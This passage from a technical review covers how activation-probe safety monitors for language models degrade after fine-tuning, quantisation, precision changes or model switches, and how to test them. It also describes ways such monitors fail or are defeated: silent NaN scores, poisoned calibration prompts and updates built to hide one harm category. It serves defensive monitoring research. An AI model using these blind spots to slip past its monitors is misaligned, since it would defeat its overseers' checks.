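| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantisation is meant to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) also reports a mild effect of quantisation. Storing Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits reduced the separation of harmful content by 4.4%.

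The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker, because Duan's QLoRA models were all trained on safety data, while the LoRA results are averaged over safety, privacy and general training. When Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both methods, neither was consistently worse.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes fitted to XSTest in 8%. This order may not hold for other training data. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples, ordinary XSTest probes lost about 0.05 to 0.10 on average.

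In most cases the activations still separated the classes. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan checked. Duan also repaired the original probes without using labels. This method runs the same prompts through both models, fits a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and scores w·(Ah′(x)), where w is the original probe. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the loss, but the actual results were better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to about 0.86, their original level.

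Duan could partly predict the losses from facts known before the update, such as the task, the layer and the geometry of the probe. For kinds of update excluded from the predictor's training, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new model, the advantage was small (0.67 compared with 0.64). Such a predictor can help a developer decide which probes to check first, but the developer still has to check them.

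### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

Shire and Kim measured how many harmless prompts a frozen threshold would flag after an update, which Duan did not. Their 18 comparisons covered 16 public updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. None of them would have been a concern under Duan's AUROC criteria.

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
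|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4× | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2× | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055× | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | 1.06× | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

(The second column averages the ratios from many random splits of the data, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the average rates.)

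The third update is the most dangerous because nobody complains when a monitor misses twice as many harmful requests as before, whereas users do report false alarms.

Nine of the ten large increases came from the ten comparisons that started from a base model. It is unclear whether the step from base to chat model caused them, because the prompt format differed too. In nine of those ten comparisons, Shire and Kim left out the chat formatting that they used for chat models elsewhere, and in the tenth the format changed along with the model.

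Most of the changes in false alarms came from the average and spread of the harmless scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model of Shire and Kim replaces each old score s with

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives 1% false alarms. If the average rises to 0.5, false alarms rise to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.3, they reach 8%. If harmful scores change by the same formula, AUROC stays the same. In 63 tests on nine of the updates, the formula came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a shift in the average alone.

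General measures of how much a model has changed don't reliably predict false alarms. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity between activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet false alarms tripled. The amount of training doesn't reliably predict them either. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety dataset for 25 steps, false alarms at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on Alpaca. On both datasets, training for 400 steps led to fewer false alarms than training for 25, though each result comes from a single training run.

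### Batch size, precision and hardware

A model's activations for the same input can change even when its weights do not, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent any number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum is rounded back to 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. The order of additions can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the hardware processes together.

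Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with different batch sizes (4, 8 or 16) and number formats (32-bit, or the 16-bit formats bfloat16 and float16). Khatri trained each of 768 probes under one configuration to classify film reviews or spam, then tested it under the others. The two larger models needed a different graphics processor for 32-bit runs, so some comparisons change both the number format and the hardware.

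For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Because new errors and new corrections can cancel out, Khatri also compared decisions example by example and found that only 0.076% flipped.

Probes that read the model's output were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of decisions differed between runs, mainly because the model had generated different text, although accuracy had changed by only 0.31 points on average. When the batch size changed in bfloat16, the twentieth token differed between the two runs in 25% of cases. Decisions flipped in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% where it matched at every position checked. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no recorded token and no decision.

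Khatri's labels described the original review or message, so the probe's verdict should not have flipped when the model changed. If a monitor classifies the model's answers instead, a flip may be correct, because the changed model may give an answer that deserves a different label. Film reviews and spam are also easier to classify than disguised attacks. A safety monitor with more scores near its threshold would probably flip more often.

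Changing only the hardware seems to matter little. Shire and Kim ran Mistral-7B on two types of graphics processor and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value.

In one serious numerical failure, Gemma-3-4B running in float16 produced activations above the format's maximum of 65,504, and every activation Khatri recorded from the middle of the model onwards became "not a number" (NaN). By the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is never greater than a threshold, so a monitor that flags scores above τ would pass everything without an error message. The software should check for NaN values explicitly.

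### Describing a prompt by its distance from others

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes portable by replacing the activations with a description that different models share. They choose several hundred example prompts, called anchors, and run them through each model. They then describe a new prompt x by the angle between its activation and that of each anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) )

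With 300 anchors, this relative representation gives each prompt 300 numbers, in the same order for every model, whatever the size of its activation vectors. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can be applied to another without new labels.

The method works when the two models arrange prompts in a similar way. Suppose one model places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new prompt at (0.87, 0.5), which is 30° from the first anchor and 60° from the second. A second model rotates this arrangement by 90°, so the prompt lies at (−0.5, 0.87). An ordinary probe with w = (1, 0) scores the prompt 0.87 in the first model and −0.5 in the second. The prompt's angles to the anchors are still 30° and 60°, so a probe that takes these angles as input gives the same score in both models.

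Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. For each new model, they used the probe that had transferred best among the other models. These probes detected unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the model itself. Performance dropped more at a fixed false-alarm rate. In a related test, where probes predicted whether a model would call its own response safe, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while detection at 10% false alarms fell from 99.5% to 76.0%.

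Transfer between models sometimes failed completely. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the information was present but represented differently than in the other models. A developer would have needed labelled examples from GPT-OSS-20B to discover this.

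Fine-tuning also degraded anchored probes less than ordinary ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes lost at most 0.012 AUROC, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes. But the anchored probes used six layers and the ordinary ones used only one. Anchored probes limited to one layer did worse than ordinary probes in that model, so combining layers probably explains much of the benefit. Bakker and Louizos did not test whether a fixed threshold still works after fine-tuning.

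### When to recalibrate and when to retrain

If only the threshold needs to change, the developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores, as for a language whose scores have shifted. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons they tried. Realignment does not remove the need for a new threshold. In 27 tests of realignment, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one method of fitting A and in 13 cases with another.

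The stored prompts should include hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's harmless prompts more than twice as often. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When the threshold is set for 1% false alarms, about ten of 1,000 stored prompts score above it. When Shire and Kim replaced ten stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, those ten accounted for all the allowed false alarms, and the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

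Testing the monitor on harmless prompts cannot show whether it still catches harmful ones. Shire and Kim built updates that made the probe miss one category of harm while AUROC and the estimated false-alarm rate looked normal. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from each category, kept secret from the attacker, revealed this failure.

| Change | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Batch size, number format or hardware, for a monitor of prompts | Keep the probe and threshold, but check for invalid numbers |
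| The same changes, for a monitor of generated text | Compare decisions example by example, and relabel answers that changed |
| Quantisation | Keep the probe, but measure false alarms and detection again |
| Fine-tuning or a new release from the same family | Reset the threshold; realign or retrain if labelled examples show worse ranking |
| A model from another family | Train a new probe, or test an anchored one on labelled examples first |

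The advice on quantisation is cautious because Duan measured AUROC, not false alarms at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim also cite a study of a more drastic form of compression, which sets half of a model's weights to zero. After this compression, a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold.

A deception monitor also needs freshly labelled responses from the new model, because training can change when the model lies and, as with sycophancy, how it represents the lie.

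## How to test a monitor for invariance

An invariance test needs variants of a prompt that keep its correct label, and matched pairs of prompts whose correct labels differ. A monitor passes if it classifies each variant the same way as the original and classifies both prompts in each pair correctly. The developer needs to choose the labels and thresholds before running the test, because afterward it is easy to adjust them to suit the results.

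1. State the policy and decide which changes keep the label under it.
2. Build variants that keep the label and matched pairs that change it.
3. Check the labels again after every translation, rewrite or edit.
4. Freeze the probe, the threshold and anything else that affects a decision.
5. Measure scores, rankings and decisions for each group of prompts.
6. If the monitor fails, refit the threshold, then the probe, to find out why.

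### From the policy to checked prompts

Gao recommends settling eight points before a test, including what the monitor should predict, what information it has, when it reads the activations and what counts as one alarm. The developer also has to decide how the policy treats each axis of variation. Some cases will be unclear, such as an unverified claim of authorisation, and someone has to rule on them before the test. Otherwise nobody can tell which of the monitor's decisions are wrong.

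Automatic edits can change more than the developer intends. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs, using degraded images, mistyped questions and combinations of the two. The program that mistyped the questions never altered negations, numbers, question words or words of fewer than four letters, and it kept the first and last letter of each word. Two annotators read 300 edited questions and judged that all of them kept their meaning.

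Counting test variants that are identical to their originals makes a monitor look more stable than it is, because those variants cannot change its decision. Wan and Wang prepared 661,500 inputs for each model, but only 384,069 were distinct, partly because random edits sometimes left short questions unchanged.

People who know the policy should label the finished prompts without seeing the intended labels or the monitor's scores. Schwarz also recomputed his AUROCs without the 18 pairs, out of 450, in which his language-model check gave a different label from his. None changed by more than 0.0231, so disputed labels cannot explain his main results.

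Labelling errors limit how low a false-alarm rate a test can measure. If 1% of the supposedly harmless prompts are harmful, a perfect monitor will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even if a check of 300 labels finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.3%. Re-reading only the flagged prompts corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't reveal harmful prompts that the monitor missed. Reviewers should also re-read some unflagged prompts, mixed in so that they don't know which ones the monitor flagged.

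### What to measure

Freezing the monitor means fixing the probe's weights, the layer and tokens it reads, the rule for combining token scores, and the threshold. Gao also records a digital fingerprint of the thresholds before opening the test data, uses that data once, and keeps failed runs in the results.

The choice of harmless prompts for setting a monitor's threshold can determine the result of a test. Mishra and colleagues compared monitors with models' own refusals. When they set thresholds only on harmless prompts with alarming words, a linear probe was much better than refusal at catching harmful prompts, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, compared with the 4% that the models refused.

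In the formulas below, x is a prompt, x′ is its variant, and ŷ is the monitor's decision.

- **Score shift:** s(x′) − s(x), averaged separately over harmful and harmless prompts
- **Decision-flip rate:** (prompts for which ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)) / (all prompts)
- **Pair ranking:** (correctly ordered pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / (all pairs)
- **Detection rate in group g:** d_g = (harmful prompts flagged in g) / (harmful prompts in g)
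- **False-alarm rate in group g:** f_g = (harmless prompts flagged in g) / (harmless prompts in g)
- **Worst group:** the lowest d_g and the highest f_g

An example with invented scores shows how the measures differ. It uses four matched pairs in English and in translation, with a threshold of 2.

| Topic | Harmful, English | Harmless, English | Harmful, translated | Harmless, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
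| Malware | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Explosives | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Fraud | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Burglary | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Translation lowers the scores of harmful requests by 1.35 on average and those of harmless requests by only 0.13. Two of the eight decisions flip, both on harmful requests (fraud and burglary), so the flip rate is 25%. Detection falls from 100% to 50%, pair ranking from 100% to 75%, and AUROC from 1 to 0.75. The false-alarm rate stays at 25% because the monitor wrongly flags the harmless explosives request in both languages. This error doesn't raise the flip rate, so a low flip rate alone is not enough to show that a monitor works.

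| Measure | Level of invariance it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score shift | none directly, but it helps explain changed decisions | whether scores cross the threshold |
| Decision-flip rate | decision | errors that stay the same |
| Detection and false alarms, by group and in the worst group | decision | why the monitor failed |
| Pair ranking | ranking, within pairs only | overlap between different pairs |
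| AUROC | ranking | a misplaced threshold |
| AUROC of a newly trained probe | separation | whether the old probe still works |

(A developer who wants a check that is independent of the model's refusals also needs the disagreement statistic, Π.)

Using the same prompts in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a monitor catches 190 of 200 harmful prompts in English and 180 of 200 in another language. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. If the second set is a translation of the first, and ten prompts change from caught to missed while none change from missed to caught, that probability falls to about 0.2%.

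An overall false-alarm rate can also hide the fact that most of the alarms come from one group. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a comparison monitor that didn't use activations flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace chat program. The Slack rate is based on only two alarms in 14 cases, which is too few for a reliable estimate but is a reason to collect more Slack cases.

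### Finding the cause of a failure

When the frozen monitor fails on new data, the developer can split that data in two, using one part for refitting and the other for testing. The developer first refits only the threshold. If that restores good decisions, the original monitor still ranks the new examples well. If it doesn't, the developer trains a new probe, and if that works, the activations still separate the classes. Both members of a matched pair must stay in the same part, or the new probe can do well on a test prompt merely because it was trained on that prompt's partner.

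Schwarz's matched pairs illustrate the procedure. In the three models for which he trained new probes, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 44% to 50% with the old probes and threshold, 23% to 33% with the old probes and a new threshold, and 4% to 11% with the new probes. A misplaced threshold therefore caused part of the error. The rest of the improvement may not come from the new direction alone, because the new probes used different layers and only the last token, while the old ones took the maximum over all tokens. Refitting the probe with the same layer and token handling before changing either would avoid this ambiguity.

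A failed refit is weaker evidence than a successful one. A new probe may fail because the activations don't contain the distinction, or because it was trained on too few examples or on the wrong layer.

### Why AUROC is not enough

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted difference-of-averages probes to 12 small models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.975 but detected only 65% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The averages over all 12 models were 0.975 and 71%. The guard model ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 and detected 30%.

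AUROC gives equal weight to every comparison between a harmful and a harmless prompt. Detection at 1% false alarms depends on how many harmful prompts score higher than 99% of harmless ones. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.975 corresponds to 67% detection, close to what Llorente-Saguer measured. Catching 95% of harmful prompts would take an AUROC of about 0.9975. ShieldGemma's detection rate of 30% is well below the 44% that its AUROC implies, so it must give very high scores to more harmless prompts than a bell curve would predict.

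Small differences in AUROC can therefore come with large differences in detection. A second way of fitting the direction raised AUROC on the same Qwen model by only 0.013, to 0.988, but raised detection from 65% to 83%. When Llorente-Saguer applied a probe fitted on the base version of Gemma-3-1B to the chat version, AUROC was 0.922 and detection was 17.5%. A probe fitted on the chat version itself had an AUROC of 0.979 and detection of 75.1%.

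These detection rates are also best cases. Llorente-Saguer set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using the test scores themselves, so the rates show how well the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts near that threshold, rather than how a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance would perform. The test also had only 750 harmless prompts, so the seven or eight with the highest scores determine the threshold. The 95% interval for the 65% detection rate runs from 55% to 74%, while the interval for the AUROC runs from 0.968 to 0.981.

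Choosing between probes by AUROC can select the worse monitor for a given false-alarm limit. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal-prediction probe to rank well specifically at false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach at 5% reduced detection, so it isn't a dependable method.

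### Controls that read only the text

A high test score means little if something much simpler than the activations can match it. The simplest control ranks prompts by length. Balani and Panda ran this control before using any model and got an AUROC of 0.688 on their easy negatives and 0.534 on XSTest. They conclude that a probe which separates XSTest's two classes cannot be relying on length or grammatical form.

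That conclusion is too strong. If every harmful prompt has 20 words, and half the harmless ones have 10 and half have 30, ranking by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, yet length identifies every harmful prompt. Testing length also doesn't measure differences in grammar. Devbunova used a stricter control by matching the whole distribution of lengths, so that each class had about as many short, medium and long prompts as the other.

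Even when length does not reveal the label, another feature may. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench's prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca's almost never do, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark has an AUROC above 0.99. He removed final punctuation before fitting anything. Common word-count software discards punctuation, so it is worth running a second version that counts short sequences of characters.

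The other two controls are a word-count classifier and a classifier that uses text embeddings. If the word-count classifier does as well as the probe, the test cannot show that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. If the embedding classifier does as well, the probe's only advantage on that data may be that it needs less compute.

Both controls need the same training examples as the probe. Mishra and colleagues found that, with 500 examples per class, the best probe reading the end of the instruction had an AUROC of 0.77 on reworded prompts, against 0.80 for an embedding classifier. With 2,000 per class, a linear probe reached 0.81 and the same type of embedding classifier 0.79. Comparing the probe trained on 2,000 examples per class with the embedding classifier trained on 500 would have made the activations look useful at either training set size.

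A monitor that beats a trained word-count classifier may still rely on wording, because the classifier may have learned the wrong words. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests probes that distinguish moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. Word-count classifiers were perfect on the original data but no better than chance on rewritten questions, where the activation probe was 59% accurate. A hand-written list of keywords was 75% accurate on those rewritten questions, so their wording still contained clues that the word-count classifiers had not learned to use. Developers should therefore also test a hand-written list of the most obvious keywords for each class.

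### Holding out whole datasets

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer divides the examples at random and trains on some while testing on others. Each dataset then contributes to both parts, and a probe can do well by recognising its style. Holding out a whole dataset removes that advantage, and AUROC was lower in all four of Fomin's main models when he did so. (Mishra and colleagues cite this result as showing that held-out-dataset tests overstate generalisation, but it was ordinary cross-validation that did.)

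The size of the drop varied a lot between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one prompt-injection dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not trained on other examples from it, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The results also depended on the model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in tool output, whereas one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

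Held-out test data can also overlap with training data. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set made by holding out whole families of examples, with no exact copies of training examples. But all 114,321 test examples were built from phrases that also appeared in training, and those phrases determined the labels. The overlap had been in the project's records from the start, but nobody had read that field. Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each prompt in the same split as its rewrites, its matched partner and any near-duplicates.

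Many held-out datasets contain only one class, which makes AUROC impossible to calculate. Of the 29 datasets that David and colleagues held out in turn, nine were entirely malicious and 13 entirely harmless. The best average AUROC, 0.918, is therefore an average over only the remaining seven.

A dataset with only one class can still reveal a bad threshold. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious emails from lists of words. On the four held-out sources with both classes, AUROC averaged 0.71, close to the 0.73 from a random split. On one source that contained only malicious emails, the classifier missed 71% of them, which AUROC alone would not have shown.

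Holding out a dataset to test a monitor does not help much if the other datasets resemble it. Fomin warns that the test is too easy when the datasets were built the same way, and may be too easy or too hard when they don't resemble real traffic. He suggests choosing datasets with different formats and kinds of attack, and checking that they differ by training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier might rely on punctuation, so its success does not prove that the datasets differ in any way that matters.

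The harmful and harmless examples may also differ in topic in every dataset, including the held-out ones. Llorente-Saguer fitted his second type of direction on AdvBench and Alpaca alone. On two other harmful collections, its average AUROC was still at least 0.96, whether the harmless prompts came from Alpaca or XSTest. Schwarz adapted the difference-of-averages version for larger models and got 0.70 to 0.86 on his matched pairs. The models and some details differ, but the comparison suggests that a probe can pass a held-out-dataset test and still fail to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, so a developer needs to test on both held-out datasets and matched pairs.

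Each time developers use held-out data to choose a monitor's settings, that data becomes more like training data. For three of his four main models, Fomin reports results from the layer and token position with the best held-out accuracy, so those results are probably a little optimistic. Setting aside another dataset until every choice is final would avoid this.

### How many prompts a claim needs

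Three of Schwarz's probes flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but their true false-alarm rates could still be above zero. If a probe's false-alarm rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 250 and f = 1.46%, this probability is 2.5%, so the usual two-sided 95% interval for the rate runs from 0 to about 1.5%.

A developer usually cares only about the upper limit and can use a one-sided 95% bound, which allows a 5% chance of error on that side. To show that the rate is below α with no false alarms, the developer needs

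n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Gao uses the same formula to find the smallest number of harmless examples that can support a threshold.

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Harmless prompts needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(With the two-sided interval, ruling out 0.1% takes 3,688.)

These are minimum numbers, and a good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, it has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 2,995 prompts. With one false alarm, the developer needs about 4,700 prompts to establish the same limit.

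The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Three hundred prompts translated into ten languages are not 3,000 independent trials, because a prompt that causes a false alarm in Spanish will often cause one in French. In one of Gao's tests with a web-browsing agent, the test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but the data for setting the threshold covered only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of alarms as a success.

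Measuring a detection rate takes fewer prompts because a larger error is acceptable. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 82% to 95%. Small groups give much less precise estimates. Schwarz's categories contained only seven legitimate requests each. If the probe flagged all seven in a category, that result by itself shows only that the true rate of flagging for that category is probably above 59%.

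When a monitor is tested on many groups of prompts, the worst group can look bad by chance. Suppose a developer tests 120 groups of 100 harmless prompts each, and the true false-alarm rate is 1% in every group. At least one group will show a false-alarm rate of 4% or more about 89% of the time. The developer should retest the worst-scoring group with new prompts before treating it as a real weakness.

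### Testing changes in combination

Changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Balani and Panda's probe ranked hard negatives well in English and easy negatives well in Amharic, but its ranking of hard negatives in Amharic was near chance.

Two changes together can reduce detection much more than either does alone, even when their effects on the score simply add up. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 2, so the monitor catches 98% of them. Translation lowers every score by 0.5, and so does adding a long document. Either change alone reduces detection to 84%, but both together reduce it to 50%. A developer who has measured the two score shifts separately can predict this drop and test that combination first.

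The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Ten languages, four kinds of harmless prompt and three lengths make 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations. Pairwise testing, a standard method in software engineering, only requires every pair of settings to appear together at least once. That takes at least 40 combinations here, because there are 10 × 4 = 40 pairs of language and kind of harmless prompt, and each combination includes only one of them.

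Forty cells are also enough. If the languages are numbered 0 to 9 and the prompt types 0 to 3, the developer can add the two numbers, divide the sum by 3 and use the remainder (0, 1 or 2) to choose the length. Every language and every type of harmless prompt then appears with every length.

This plan tests only 40 of the 120 cells, because it tries each pair of language and prompt type at a single length. A failure confined to long Amharic hard negatives therefore has a two-in-three chance of going unnoticed. If the monitor fails on Amharic hard negatives of every length, the failure will show up in one of the 40 cells, provided that cell contains enough prompts.

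Software engineers have found that testing every pair of settings catches most faults but not all. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures in early versions of a web browser and a web server, and that none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, therefore says that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings. With only three axes, covering every combination of three settings means testing all 120 cells.

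To measure what pairwise testing missed in their models, Wan and Wang combined five kinds of image change with five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question. In the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 tests of a single change failed at least one combination. Pairwise sets of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of these questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and ordering the tests based on other models' failures found about 80%.

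Those percentages may not apply to safety monitors, because the models were answering questions rather than flagging harm. The models also usually failed very few of the combinations for each affected question, and fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests overall. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so random variation explains only a small part of the gap. A developer with records from an earlier monitor could likewise use its failures to decide what to test first.

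Pairwise testing saves less work for a monitor than for ordinary software, because most of the work is writing and checking prompts, not running them. Testing 40 cells with 299 harmless prompts each takes 11,960 prompts, enough to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate in any cell that raises no alarms. Testing all 120 cells with 30 harmless prompts each takes 3,600. A cell that raises no alarms in 30 prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%, but a cell with a true rate of 30% will almost certainly raise at least one. Each cell also needs some harmful prompts, because a change that lowers every score can make the monitor miss them without causing any false alarms. The developer can then use the remaining prompts on the cells that look worst and on those where the separate score shifts predict problems.
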